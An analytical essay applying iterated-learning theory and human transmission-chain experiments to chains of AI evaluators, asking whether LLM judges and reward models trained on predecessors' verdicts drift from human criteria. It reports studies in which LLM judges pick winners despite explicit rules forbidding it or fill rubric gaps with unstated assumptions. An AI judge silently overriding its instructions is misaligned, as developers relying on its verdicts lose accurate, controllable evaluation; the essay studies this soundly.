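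This happens because the two kinds of learner give the same evidence different weight. When ten sentences arrive, the weakly biased learners give them 10/13 of the weight and the stubborn ones only 10/21. The weakly biased learners therefore mostly repeat what the stubborn ones produced, while the stubborn ones imitate them much less. In the mixed chain, the weakly biased learners followed the rule 36% of the time, compared with the 67% they expected. The stubborn ones moved only from 9% to 17.5%.

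The effect grows with the number of examples. Suppose that two kinds of evaluator take turns at random in the pass-mark chain. One kind has a prior centred on 80 that counts for four examples, and the other has a prior centred on 60 that counts for one. With $n$ examples per generation, the long-run expected mark is an average of 80 and 60 in which the weights are proportional to

$$\frac{4}{n+4} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{n+1}$$

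The expected mark is 72.3 with one example per generation and 75.5 with sixteen, and it approaches 76 as the number grows. When every evaluator had the same prior, extra examples only slowed the chain down. Here they also shift where it settles toward the more stubborn evaluators' prior, because the other evaluators copy even more readily. Navarro and colleagues found the same pattern when they widened the bottleneck in a similar simulation.

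A small minority with a strong preference can move a chain away from the average prior. In one of their simulations, 95% of learners had no preference about the rule and 5% strongly favoured it, so the average expectation was about 52%, but the chain ended up following the rule almost 80% of the time. When the learners were maximisers, nearly everyone followed it by the hundredth generation.

Extreme learners don't always shift the average, though. Navarro and colleagues also simulated populations in which every learner had its own prior. In five of the six versions the average belief hardly moved, and it moved substantially only when the most extreme learners were also the most confident and most of them leaned the same way. Ferdinand and Zuidema found that mixed groups of sampling learners averaged out, which Navarro and colleagues attribute to priors of equal strength. In nearly all these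 cases the learners became more alike, so an observer couldn't recover their separate priors from the chain.

Navarro and colleagues needed two groups of people with clearly different knowledge for an experiment, so they asked Americans and Australians who would win the 2016 Australian election. The four options included two retired politicians who weren't standing. Each of the 320 participants received a recommendation from an imaginary friend who followed Australian politics closely but had been drinking. About 60% of Americans took the friend's advice. Australians mostly chose Malcolm Turnbull, the sitting prime minister, whatever the friend recommended.

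The researchers then simulated chains from these answers by passing each answer to a participant who had received it as advice. All-American chains settled most often on Gordon Brown, a former prime minister of Britain. Once Australians made up 10 to 20% of the chain, Turnbull became the most common answer. Because the simulations used real responses to only one question, they illustrate the mechanism better than they measure its usual size. They also show that a stubborn minority can improve a chain, since the people who ignored the advice here were the ones who knew the subject.

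If a developer rotates several models as judge, the model that responds least to earlier verdicts will probably influence the standard most, whether or not it's the closest to the human criteria.

### Several teachers at once

Griffiths and Kalish extended their theorem to large populations, but each of their learners still had a single teacher. Suppose instead that a new examiner inherits three essays, each marked by a different colleague, but isn't told who marked them. Two passed and one failed, and she assumes that one person marked them all. A lenient examiner would have had to make one mistake and a strict examiner two, so the marks are 19 times as likely if that person was lenient. With a prior of 0.6, her posterior for leniency is 0.97, so she is almost certain to side with the majority.

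Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, calculated that when a very large population learns like this, one language takes over almost completely. With these same numbers, the favoured language ends up with 98% of the population if both start equally common. The exact prior again matters little, since a prior of 0.51 leads to almost the same share as 0.6.

However, the outcome depends heavily on the starting state. If fewer than about 45% of the population speak the favoured language at first, the other language becomes dominant despite its lower prior. An initial majority can sustain itself indefinitely, whereas the founder's influence always faded in the single-teacher chain.

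More examples strengthen this conformity, whereas in a chain of maximising learners they often make the favoured hypothesis less dominant. When Smith varied the number of teachers and examples separately, two teachers were enough for one language to dominate. In a larger model with 27 languages, even the ranking changed. Some languages with a fairly high prior ended up rarer than those with the lowest, because they lost out to similar languages with a higher prior.

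Ferdinand and Zuidema found a compatible result in small groups, where two sampling learners per generation were enough to stop the chain from converging to the prior. They attribute this to each learner considering only hypotheses in which all the data came from one language, even though two speakers with different languages produce a mixture. Groups of maximising learners avoid this problem because learners with the same prior and the same data nearly always choose the same hypothesis. Such a group behaves like one maximising learner that passes on more data.

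The conformity therefore depends on a fairly naive learner. Smith suggests that the original theorem might hold again if learners expected their teachers to disagree. The model also leaves out learning within a generation and social structure, such as groups that learn mainly from their own members.

If developers train new evaluators on the pooled verdicts of many earlier ones, human criteria that start with a clear majority could survive even if the models' prior favors different criteria. But a shared bias that gains a majority could then become just as hard to remove.

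### When the cases themselves influence the standard

The theorem assumes that the essays an examiner sees are no evidence of the right standard without their marks. But if hardly any of the essays cite sources, she may doubt that her school fails every essay without sources, even before she sees any marks.

Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, worked out what happens when learners reason like this about language. Let $x$ be the set of things a learner encounters, and let $Q(x)$ be the probability that the world presents that set. If each learner sees a representative sample, the chain's long-run distribution is approximately

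$$\pi(h) \approx \sum_x P(h \mid x)\,Q(x)$$

The limiting probability of a hypothesis $h$ is the average of $P(h \mid x)$, the probability a learner would give $h$ after seeing only the cases $x$, weighted by how often each set of cases occurs. If the cases carry no information about the hypothesis, $P(h \mid x)$ equals $P(h)$ and the limit is the prior, as in the original theorem. If they do carry information, changing the cases changes the limit even when the prior stays the same.

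Perfors and Navarro tested the idea with 36 squares that varied in size and brightness. In the size condition the sizes fell into two clear groups, in the colour condition the shades did, and in the control condition both varied evenly. Each chain started with a random word for every square. Each participant learned the words for half the squares and then named all 36, and these names became the next participant's language. After 20 participants, words in the size condition mostly separated small squares from large ones, and words in the colour condition mostly separated dark from light.

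On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groupings, the final languages in both the size and colour conditions scored about 0.7 against the expected division and less than 0.1 against the other. The control languages scored less than 0.1 against either division. Each condition had only two chains, so the result is preliminary, but all four chains in the size and colour conditions moved in the predicted direction.

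Perfors and Navarro argue that counting the squares as part of the prior saves the theorem only if all learners have seen exactly the same items, because the proof requires a shared prior.

The mix of answers evaluators see could therefore move their standard even if nobody changes the models or supplies a human label. For example, a stream of mostly long answers could make length seem normal.

### Samples that keep growing

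The founder's standard eventually fades if the bottleneck is fixed, however wide it is. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, proved that sampling learners can avoid this if each generation receives slightly more data than the last. The extra data still come only from the previous learner, so they contain no new information about the original standard.

When there are finitely many hypotheses, it's enough for the learner at generation $t$ to receive

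$$m_t = \frac{4}{d^2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{k\,t}{\delta\,p}\right)$$

examples. Here $k$ is the number of hypotheses, $p$ is the prior probability of the founder's hypothesis, and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance that a learner in any given generation holds a different one. The distance $d$ measures how easily data can distinguish the founder's hypothesis from its closest rival. It's 0 if they produce identical data and 1 if they never produce the same data.

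For the two grading standards, $d^2$ is about 0.48. To keep a strict founder's standard in every generation with at least 95% probability, it would be enough to give the first successor about 38 essays, the tenth 57, the hundredth 76 and the thousandth 95. Each tenfold increase in the length of the chain requires only 19 more essays, because the chance of a misleading stack of essays falls exponentially with its size. Under this schedule, the bound on that chance shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$, so the sum of the chances stays small however long the chain runs.

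A standard that can take any value, such as a pass mark, is much harder to preserve. Two discrete grading standards are far enough apart that the next examiner identifies the right one from a large stack of essays and adopts it exactly. Possible pass marks have no such gaps between them, so each generation moves the mark a little toward 80, and these movements add up. In the example, each generation closes $4/(m_t+4)$ of the remaining distance. If the number of examples $m_t$ grows only in proportion to $t$, the sum of these fractions still increases without limit.

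Chazelle and Wang's theorem therefore requires samples that grow slightly faster than that. One schedule that satisfies it uses 240 examples in the first generation, about 7,600 in the tenth and 240,000 in the hundredth, and would keep the expected mark within half a point of 70 forever. Smaller samples might be enough, but they would still have to keep growing.

They also consider learners who each pick a teacher at random from everyone earlier in the chain, including the founder. The number of samples then needs to grow only slightly faster than the logarithm of $t$, because learners can sometimes skip the generations in which the drift built up.

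Machine-made verdicts are cheap, so a developer could enlarge an evaluator's training set at each generation. But the larger sets would preserve the first evaluator's mistakes as faithfully as the human criteria it had learned.

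## The argument that AI evaluators drift toward model priors

Griffiths and Kalish's theorem and its exceptions describe learners in general. They apply to AI evaluators only if each part of the model has a counterpart in an evaluation pipeline. The counterparts differ a little depending on whether an evaluator passes on verdicts or a rubric.

| In the model | Passing on verdicts | Passing on a rubric |
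|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The standard the evaluator applies | The standard the evaluator applies |
| Data | Scored answers or labelled pairs | The text of the rubric |
| Learner | The next judge or reward model | The next judge |
| Bottleneck | How many examples fit in the prompt or training set | How much the text specifies |
| First data | Cases that people labelled | A rubric that people wrote |

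A rubric counts as data rather than as the standard itself, because each judge has to interpret it. Two judges given the same rubric can mark differently if they disagree about what "well supported" means or how much it matters compared with the other criteria. The learner includes the prompt and training procedure as well as the model, because the same model may infer a different standard from the same verdicts if either one changes.

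Given this mapping, the argument for drift has five premises:

1. Each evaluator learns its standard from its predecessor's output.
2. That output leaves the standard partly open, so the new evaluator's inductive bias fills the gap.
3. Successive evaluators share the bias.
4. The bias differs from the human criteria.
5. No independent human evidence enters the chain.

If all five premises hold, the standard should move over the generations away from the human criteria and toward whatever the models' shared bias favours. Without a shared bias, the standard could still change in an unpredictable direction, like the handaxes that grew in some chains and shrank in others. If the bias matched the human criteria, the drift would improve the standard. The last premise is the easiest for a developer to change, by adding human labels, though how many labels a chain needs is a separate question.

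*EvalSafetyGap* calls the worry *meta-evaluation drift*. The survey synthesises 373 studies, but its evidence for this risk comes from work on judge reliability, which found that verdicts vary with the prompt, the rubric and the language. It also cites Dorner and colleagues' theoretical caution that adding an LLM judge doesn't automatically overcome the limits of scarce data and imperfect scores. This is decent support for the idea that a rubric leaves room for bias, but it doesn't show bias building up from one evaluator to the next.

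### What "prior" means for a language model

A developer can't look up in a language model's weights how probable the model considers a given standard. Griffiths and Kalish's reading of the prior as an amount of evidence is easier to use. A developer could show a judge graded examples that favour short answers, count how many it needs before it favours short answers too, and repeat the test with long ones. If the judge needs forty examples for short answers and three for long ones, it has a prior toward long answers in the sense relevant to a transmission chain.

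The count would probably change with the wording of the prompt, so it describes a model together with its instructions. It could also change between generations. If developers train each new evaluator from the previous one's weights instead of from a common base model, whatever the previous evaluator learned becomes part of the next one's prior, and the theorem's assumption of a shared prior would fail.

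Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, avoid the word altogether. They think it may be a mistake to assume that language models have priors in the way people do. When they pass texts along chains of models, they look for an attractor, which they define as the equilibrium point that repeated transmission may approach. They measure a property of each text, such as its length, at the start and end of many chains, and fit a straight line:

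$$x_{\text{end}} = I + s\,x_{\text{start}}$$

If the slope $s$ is close to 0, chains end up in the same place wherever they began, but if it is close to 1, differences between the starting texts persist. The attractor is $I/(1-s)$, the value that the line with intercept $I$ leaves unchanged.

The same method works on the pass marks from the earlier illustration, where the people wanted 70 and the evaluators' prior was centred on 80. With sixteen examples per generation, ten generations give a slope of 0.107 and an intercept of 71.4, so the attractor is 71.4/(1 − 0.107), or 80. Someone who didn't know the evaluators' prior could find its centre by starting chains at several different marks.

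An attractor doesn't always match the prior. The maximising examiners had a prior of 0.6 for leniency but ended up lenient 95% of the time, so a developer who predicted the outcome from their exact prior would have badly underestimated the drift. An attractor also describes only the property being measured. Perez and colleagues note that iterated learning predicts how a learner's hypothesis will change, while their method tracks a particular trait of the output. An evaluator's pass rate might stay at 50% for ten generations while its criterion changed from accuracy to fluency.

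The argument for drift requires a bias that pushes in a consistent direction at each step, but it doesn't require language models to be Bayesian. But "toward model priors" then has to mean toward wherever the biases lead when applied repeatedly, and one judge's preferences may be a poor predictor of that.

### A rubric can be copied word for word

Many AI judges don't learn from a predecessor. Their rubric is a text file, which a developer can keep unchanged when replacing the underlying model. A computer can copy that file repeatedly without error, whereas Bartlett's participants had to reconstruct a story from memory.

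AI judges can interpret the same rubric in different ways, even when its text is copied exactly. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) call this "rubric execution drift" in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*. A judge's interpretation can depend on the phrasing of the prompt, the order of the criteria, the output format or the model. This variation between readings needn't accumulate over generations. When the researchers had four models score student essays with the same rubric, agreement with human scores ranged from 0.20 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.48 for Llama-3.1-70B, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

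In their remedy, a model turns the rubric into a checklist once, and the checklist then stays fixed. The judge must cite evidence from the essay for its checklist decisions. A statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored essays then converts the results to the human scale. With this procedure, all four models reached between 0.68 and 0.72. The gains were less consistent on a set of summaries, where other methods did better with the two Llama models. Hong and colleagues also report that the final calibration alone can't account for the improvement. Still, the procedure uses 200 human judgments that the competing methods in the main comparison didn't have, so the results partly show the benefit of anchor data.

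Even without a remedy, evaluators drift much less when each misreads the original rubric than when each also inherits the previous one's misreading. If ten evaluators in the pass-mark example each learned from the same sixteen human examples, all ten would have an expected mark of 72, whereas the tenth in a chain would have an expected mark of 78.9. A fixed human-written rubric has a similar effect, because every judge works from the original and adds only its own error.

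This objection defeats the first premise for any judge that works only from a fixed, human-written prompt. It doesn't apply to a reward model that is trained on another evaluator's labels and may never receive the rubric. It also fails when a developer adds the old judge's verdicts to the prompt as worked examples, or lets a model rewrite the criteria, as Kleinkop and colleagues' system does. A developer can usually tell whether the objection applies by checking what went into the new evaluator.

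### How much a rubric leaves open

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a rubric that doesn't determine which of two answers is better. Someone asks how to get to campus. One answer names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other recommends a single option in a few words. The rubric has four criteria, and each answer meets two of them. The first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 if naming options and costs counts for more, and the second wins by the same margin if choosing one option and being brief count for more. The rubric gives no weights, so a judge that picks a winner has added an assumption of its own. The paper calls this "silent value completion" when the judge doesn't state the assumption.

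To see how often this happens, they gave judges only a list showing which answer had won each of five criteria, instead of the answers themselves. An answer won overall if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on something, the judge had to reply that the result was undetermined. The instructions explicitly banned weighting the criteria or counting how many each answer had won.

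Six open-weight models, running without step-by-step reasoning, made no mistakes when the rule gave a winner or a tie. On the 1,345 conflicts, where the rule gave neither, they often chose a winner anyway. The rate ranged from 9% for Mistral-Small-24B to 81% for GLM-4-9B. Many of these choices depended on which answer came first, but 577 stayed the same when Pan and colleagues swapped the order. All 577 favoured the answer that had won more criteria, even though the rule banned choosing a winner that way.

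That experiment shows models disobeying a rule more than filling a gap in their instructions. In a separate test of three models with reasoning switched on, only 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts broke the rule. A test of GPT-6.1-sol is more relevant to the argument because the model read the actual answers and its instructions didn't specify how to trade off the criteria. It picked a winner in 176 of 400 presentations of conflicts, and in 119 of those 176 it stated no assumption that would justify the choice. With the strict rule in the prompt, it never picked a winner. The two prompts also asked for different output formats, so the rule may not explain the whole difference, but it is plausible that a strong model will follow a rule it is given and often supply its own when it has none.

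The best evidence against the premise is in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026). Six model configurations from two developers answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, then each graded all the answers three times using each question's rubric. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, while differences between the judges explained only 0.2%, so a judge's own preferences could have had very little effect.

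Lin then removed parts of the rubric for twelve of the questions. Removing the criteria and score levels made no measurable difference as long as the judges still had the official answer. Reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects the answers rather than the judges, was 0.880 before and 0.888 after. When Lin removed the official answer as well, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by an average of 7.4% of full marks. The judges could still separate good from bad answers to a mathematics question, presumably because they could solve it themselves. On questions that they could check only against the official answer, the spread in scores between answers fell to about a third.

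So rubrics differ in how much evidence they give a judge. An official answer to an exam question determines the score almost completely, while a list of virtues such as clarity and brevity can leave it unclear which response is better. Much of what developers ask LLM judges to evaluate has no official answer. Lin's essay questions didn't either, and the judges scored all six models' essays on them within 0.04 of one another, whether the judges had a 26-level rubric or no guidance. No human marked the essays, so it isn't clear whether they were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart.

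Lin's data also show how an evaluator could learn a length bias from judges that have none, much as in the example of the history examiner's well-sourced essays. The judges didn't reward length as such. Claude Sonnet 5's answers were more than twice as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's and earned almost the same average score. But on a typical question, longer answers scored higher, with a correlation between 0.60 and 0.74 depending on the judge, because they also covered more of the rubric. If a developer trained a reward model on these verdicts without the rubric, "reward complete answers" and "reward long answers" would fit nearly equally well on most questions. Only a comparison between Sonnet's answers and Luna's would distinguish the two rules.

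### Newer models are trained differently

When developers replace a model, the new one usually has different training data and perhaps a different architecture, and it may come from another company. If its biases also differ, the shifts at each step of the chain may not accumulate.

The judges in these experiments do share some tendencies. The models that Pan and colleagues tested come from several developers, and five of the six made choices that stayed the same when the order of the answers changed, always in favour of the answer that had won more criteria. When the answers had won equally many criteria, two models never chose a winner, and the other four occasionally chose one, always the answer they saw first. The models differed up to ninefold in how often they showed these tendencies.

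Lin found similar agreement among twelve judge configurations, including six that used the developers' stronger models. Their average scores all fell between 0.845 and 0.889 of full marks. Among the original six, judges from the same model family differed by 0.021 on average, and judges from different families by 0.039. Most of this agreement surely comes from the rubric. Still, a developer who swapped one of these judges for another would see almost no change in scores, and would learn little from that about whether either judge agreed with people.

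However, the reasoning results support the objection. The same models almost stopped counting criteria when they reasoned before answering, so a bias that looks universal in one year's judges may be gone from the next year's. A forecast of where a chain will be after ten generations assumes that the bias lasts that long, and the field changes so fast that there is little reason to be confident it will.

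Evaluators with different biases still wouldn't preserve the human criteria. Suppose each new evaluator in the pass-mark chain has a prior as strong as before but centred on a different mark, and these centres scatter around the human mark of 70 with a standard deviation of 10. The expected mark stays at 70. But with sixteen examples per generation, individual chains of sampling learners eventually spread out around it with a standard deviation of about 10.5 points, slightly more than when every evaluator shared a prior. The average across many developers would be close to 70, but most of them would have a judge that was clearly too strict or too lenient.

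If the models' biases change gradually, the point toward which the chain drifts changes too. With sixteen examples, each evaluator's expected mark moves a fifth of the way toward the centre of its own prior, so the latest five evaluators together account for about two-thirds of the current expected mark. If newer models come closer to what people want, the standard would improve, even though hardly anything remained of the original human labels. If a few models with strong priors stay in rotation, they influence the standard more than the rest, as in Navarro and colleagues' simulations. Whether the drift is harmful therefore depends on how the models' biases compare with the human criteria.

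### Models learned their standards from people

Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, including reviews, marked essays and arguments about what makes an answer good. Developers then train them further on human preferences. The models' biases might therefore be a decent summary of human standards, and a better one than a small batch of labels from tired annotators. Xu and Griffiths' point about memory, that a prior matching the world corrects for noise, applies here too. A chain that moved from noisy labels toward such a prior would get closer to what people want.

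Human labels are noisy. In the MultiPref dataset, four people compare each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also give an overall preference. Pan and colleagues took the cases where one answer was at least as good on all three criteria and better on one, and predicted each person's overall preference from that person's own scores. These predictions were wrong 0.6% of the time. Predictions from the average scores of the other three raters were wrong 28.8% of the time. People combined the criteria in much the same way but disagreed a great deal about how well each answer met them.

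People may also count criteria, as the models do. In HUMAINE, another dataset, people judged pairs on four criteria and also named an overall winner. In 723 cases, three criteria favored one side, the fourth favored the other, and the person named an overall winner. That winner was the side favored by three criteria 96% of the time. A chain of evaluators that drifted toward majority counting would have lost very little by those raters' standards. It would do worse for anyone who considers safety more important than the other three criteria combined.

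There is better evidence that models score the criteria themselves differently from people. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs from MultiPref for which all four raters agreed that each answer was better on something, and gave the judges the strict rule. GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations, and Qwen3.8-27B in 35 of 46. Neither model broke the rule, because in each of these verdicts it had scored the criteria differently from the four raters and found no conflict. The sample is small, but the usual explanation, that people disagree among themselves, doesn't apply here.

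The gap looks widest for expert judgments about open-ended work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark kept only judgments the researchers had marked as strongly confident, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. On the 92 pairs that remained, another researcher would agree with the experts' preference an estimated 77% of the time.

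The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. Almost all the others scored within two standard deviations of chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the strongest models on general agentic tasks. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. Baig and colleagues thought future models could close the gap.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. The comparison also somewhat favours the researchers, because they had discussed the proposals and the models hadn't. Without the discussion and the filter for confidence, estimated agreement among the researchers was only 53%. In a comment on *TASTE*, one user of the forum LessWrong doubted that either side had the resources to form a considered opinion.

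A score near chance is also ambiguous. The model may be guessing, in which case its errors would add noise to the next evaluator's training data without pushing the standard in any direction. Or it may be consistently applying a standard unrelated to the experts', which would shift the standard in a consistent direction along the chain. Baig and colleagues found some evidence for a consistent standard. When both proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to pay too much attention to how well each one answered it. A chain of such judges might gradually come to reward proposals for restating the brief, but the benchmark tests one judge at a time, so checking this would require running a chain.

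*IdeaTaste* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the models are right and the experts wrong, at least for research ideas. Six models were given the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with what people in those areas published in 2026. The proposals covered the same tasks and methods as the human papers but rarely the same concrete approaches. In a blind review, experts rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the largest gap on expected success and the smallest on presentation. The ideas that no human paper shared did worst, so they don't look like opportunities that people had missed. However, the experiment tested what models write, and a model may judge better than it writes. The reviewers were also human experts, who could share a blind spot with the people who wrote the papers.

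The fourth premise therefore seems false or harmless for some work and plausible for other work. Rubrics tend to have gaps for the same kinds of work on which models disagree with people. A judge's bias has little effect on the grading of an exam question with an official answer, but it can greatly affect the assessment of a research proposal, which has none. Research proposals are also where the models agree least with the people whose criteria they are supposed to apply.

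## Chains of human learners and human judges

Psychologists have tested the theory on tasks where earlier experiments had shown which answers people find easiest. If people behave like the learners in the theorem, their chains should end up near those answers wherever they start, and most chains do. In some experiments, each person learns a rule from the previous person's answers. In others, people estimate or rate something, which is closer to an evaluator's work.

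### Lines and categories

People learning how one quantity depends on another tend to guess that the two rise together in a straight line, and they learn that relationship with the least training. *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information* (Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish, 2013) summarises this evidence and a chain experiment that the same researchers published in 2007. In that experiment, a student saw a horizontal bar on a screen, set the height of a vertical bar to what a hidden rule seemed to require, and then saw the correct height. After 50 of these trials, the student answered 50 more without feedback, and those answers became the next student's training examples. The researchers ran 32 chains of nine students, with eight chains from each of four starting points: a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve and random pairs.

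In 28 of the 32 chains, the answers settled on a rising line, usually within a few generations. Three chains settled on a falling line, and one hadn't settled by the end. Seven chains produced falling lines for at least one generation before moving to rising ones. A prior that strongly favours rising lines and gives falling lines a little weight would produce roughly this pattern, though nine generations are too few to measure that prior exactly.

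In the 2013 experiment, the researchers started every chain on a falling line and varied how much each person passed on. In five chains, each person learned from 4 examples. In another five, they saw the same 4 examples ten times each, and in the last five they saw 40 different examples. A chain ended when the answers flipped to a rising line or after 11 generations. All five chains with 4 examples flipped, after 1, 3, 5, 6 and 10 generations. Only two of the five chains flipped in each of the other two conditions.

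A narrower bottleneck made people's chains converge faster, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that 40 different examples, which carry more information, will slow a chain more than 4 repeated ones, but the experiment found no clear difference. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that people may perceive or remember each example slightly wrongly, so that seeing one example ten times has much the same effect as seeing ten different examples. The experiment may also have been too small to detect the difference.

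These chains tended to keep to a falling line and then switch to the rising line within a generation or so, whereas the pass mark in the earlier illustration moved gradually toward 80. The researchers take this as a sign that people's prior has separate peaks, with little weight on the lines in between. If a model's prior likewise favored two standards and none between them, an evaluator's standard could stay the same through several rounds of retraining and then change all at once.

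Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006), in *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*, measured the prior more directly by using categories. They showed people pictures of amoebae whose nuclei were round or square, black or white, and large or small, which makes eight kinds. A species was any four of the eight. Earlier studies had found that people learn a species most easily when a single feature defines it, such as a round nucleus. Each participant saw two members of a species and chose one of the fifteen possible species that contained both. The computer then drew two members at random from the chosen species and showed them in the next round, so each person was their own successor in a chain of ten rounds.

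One-feature species soon dominated, whatever species a chain started with. They account for only 6 of the 70 possible species, but the researchers estimated that they held 69% of people's prior probability. When other participants saw three members instead of two, convergence was much slower and still incomplete after ten rounds, but the estimated share was nearly the same, at 65%. This is good evidence that, for people as for the theorem's sampling learners, seeing more examples changes how fast a chain converges but not what it converges to.

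The researchers' Bayesian model matched the proportions in each round almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.997 in the two-example experiment. However, they estimated the prior from the same choices, which makes the match weaker evidence for the model. They also set aside 48 of the 117 participants in that experiment as probably answering at random. Earlier studies provide a more independent check, and their ranking of the kinds of species mostly agreed with the one from the chains. The exception was a highly symmetrical kind that people in those studies had found hardest to learn. It was more popular in the chains than several easier kinds, possibly because participants could see all the examples and options on the screen and didn't have to remember anything. If so, the layout of a task can change the prior a chain converges to, and the layout of a judge's prompt might do the same.

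### Invented languages

People can also lose distinctions that they are trying to preserve. In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) asked students to learn an "alien" language with a word for each of 27 pictures. Each picture showed a square, circle or triangle in black, blue or red that moved horizontally, bounced or spiralled. At first every picture had its own random word. Each student studied the words for about half the pictures, then named all 27. The next student was given a random half of those answers to study. The students thought they were copying the language as well as they could, and many didn't notice that the test included pictures they hadn't studied.

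After ten generations, the four chains had 2, 4, 5 and 4 words left. In one chain, *tuge* meant anything that moved horizontally and *poi* anything that spiralled, while bouncing things had a different word for each shape. The languages had become far easier to learn. On a scale where 0 means an exact copy of the previous student's words, the average error fell by 0.75 between the first generation and the last. Some late students made no errors, even on pictures they had never studied. In all four chains the words stopped distinguishing colours, and one student concluded that colour wasn't important to the aliens.

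A chain like this could badly mislead a developer who checked each new evaluator only against the previous one. Agreement between neighbours rose as the languages lost nearly everything they had started with, because a language with four words is much easier to copy than one with 27. Similarly, a judge that has reduced a ten-point scale to "good" and "bad" will be easy for its successor to imitate.

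Kirby and colleagues then ran four new chains with one change. If a student had used the same word for several pictures, the researchers removed all but one of those pictures from the next student's study set. The students did not know about this filter. Their languages ended with 16, 12, 12 and 23 words, and they still became easier to learn, with the average error falling by 0.43. In one chain, the words came to have separate parts for colour, shape and motion. For example, a black circle that bounced was *nehoplo*, and a blue one was *lahoplo*.

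The students in both experiments had the same task and came from the same kind of population, so the difference in the languages must come mostly from the filter. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that learners know how their data was produced, and these students couldn't correct for the missing pictures. Developers also filter training data. If they discarded every comparison that a judge had called a tie, the next evaluator would learn mostly from decisive verdicts and might pick a winner where people would call a tie.

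Other artificial languages have changed in ways that match biases seen elsewhere. Kirby and colleagues' 2014 review describes chains in which small languages with unpredictable variation became more regular, and others in which invented colour vocabularies came to resemble the colour terms of real languages. The colour result is particularly useful because researchers can compare the end of a laboratory chain with evidence from outside the laboratory.

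### Judging how far a light moves

In a completely dark room, a small stationary light seems to drift. Muzafer Sherif found in the 1930s that when people estimate aloud how far it has moved, most give answers close to those they have just heard, even if the earlier speakers are the experimenter's confederates and exaggerate wildly. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) describes how Jacobs and Campbell turned this into an experiment on tradition in 1961. They seated real participants with confederates who gave inflated estimates. After each round, one member left and a newcomer joined. Eventually all the confederates had gone, and newcomers were learning only from other real participants.

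The confederates said 15 or 16 inches, while groups without confederates settled at about 4. The planted norm decayed toward the natural one in every version of the experiment, and starting with more confederates made little clear difference. According to Mesoudi and Whiten, the planted norm's influence remained detectable for about four or five generations after the last confederate left. Jacobs and Campbell attributed the decay to newcomers, who each guessed a little lower than the people they had learned from and then taught their lower estimates to others. Much the same happens in the pass-mark example, where every evaluator leans slightly toward its prior and passes on the result.

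MacNeil and Sherif, in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* (1976), thought that this norm had collapsed because it was so implausible. It was about four times the natural distance and allowed only an inch of variation, whereas people's ordinary estimates spread over about seven inches. MacNeil and Sherif planted two norms with a more natural spread. In one condition, the confederates' estimates ranged from 9 to 15 inches, centred on 12, and in the other from 15 to 21, centred on 18. A third condition had no confederates.

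The participants were boys aged 16 to 19 in groups of four. Each boy gave 30 estimates per generation, and then MacNeil and Sherif replaced one member of the group. In the planted conditions, three generations included confederates and eight more had none. They ran two groups in each condition and found the following averages, in inches. The percentages are the share of all estimates within the planted range.

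| Generation after the confederates left | No planted norm | Planted norm of 12 | Within 9–15 | Planted norm of 18 | Within 15–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last one with a confederate | – | 11.8 | 97% | 16.9 | 79% |
| 1 | 6.0 | 11.2 | 91% | 15.9 | 63% |
| 2 | 5.2 | 10.6 | 83% | 13.1 | 28% |
| 3 | 3.8 | 10.5 | 74% | 10.6 | 18% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 9.9 | 72% | 8.2 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.2 | 9.9 | 65% | 7.6 | 2% |
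| 6 | 5.0 | 8.2 | 37% | 7.0 | 1% |
| 7 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 37% | 7.1 | 1% |
| 8 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 27% | 6.5 | 2% |

Both planted norms moved toward the natural one, and the less arbitrary norm lasted longer. The percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because a group that averages 7 inches will still make some estimates above 9 but hardly any above 15. But the averages show it too. By the fourth generation, the groups that started at 18 inches were giving lower estimates than those that started at 12, and they continued to do so.

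The simple pass-mark model doesn't predict that crossing, because every chain in it loses the same proportion of its remaining distance per generation. Measured from the natural groups' final average of 4.6 inches, the 18-inch groups lost about 21% of their remaining distance per generation and the 12-inch groups about 12%. MacNeil and Sherif explain this by arguing that people don't fully accept a norm that is too far from what they would have settled on themselves. With two groups per condition, the crossing could be luck, but the explanation is plausible. If evaluators similarly discount strange examples, human criteria that differ greatly from a model's biases would disappear faster than the simple pass-mark model predicts.

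Each generation here also changes less than in most chains, since three of the four members stay. If the longest-serving member left each time, the fourth generation without confederates was the first in which nobody had ever sat with one. The 12-inch groups still averaged 9.9 inches at that point, more than twice the natural distance, so the norm had passed between people who had never met a confederate. A developer who replaces a panel's judges one at a time would be running this kind of overlapping chain, and might see less drift per replacement than in a chain of single judges.

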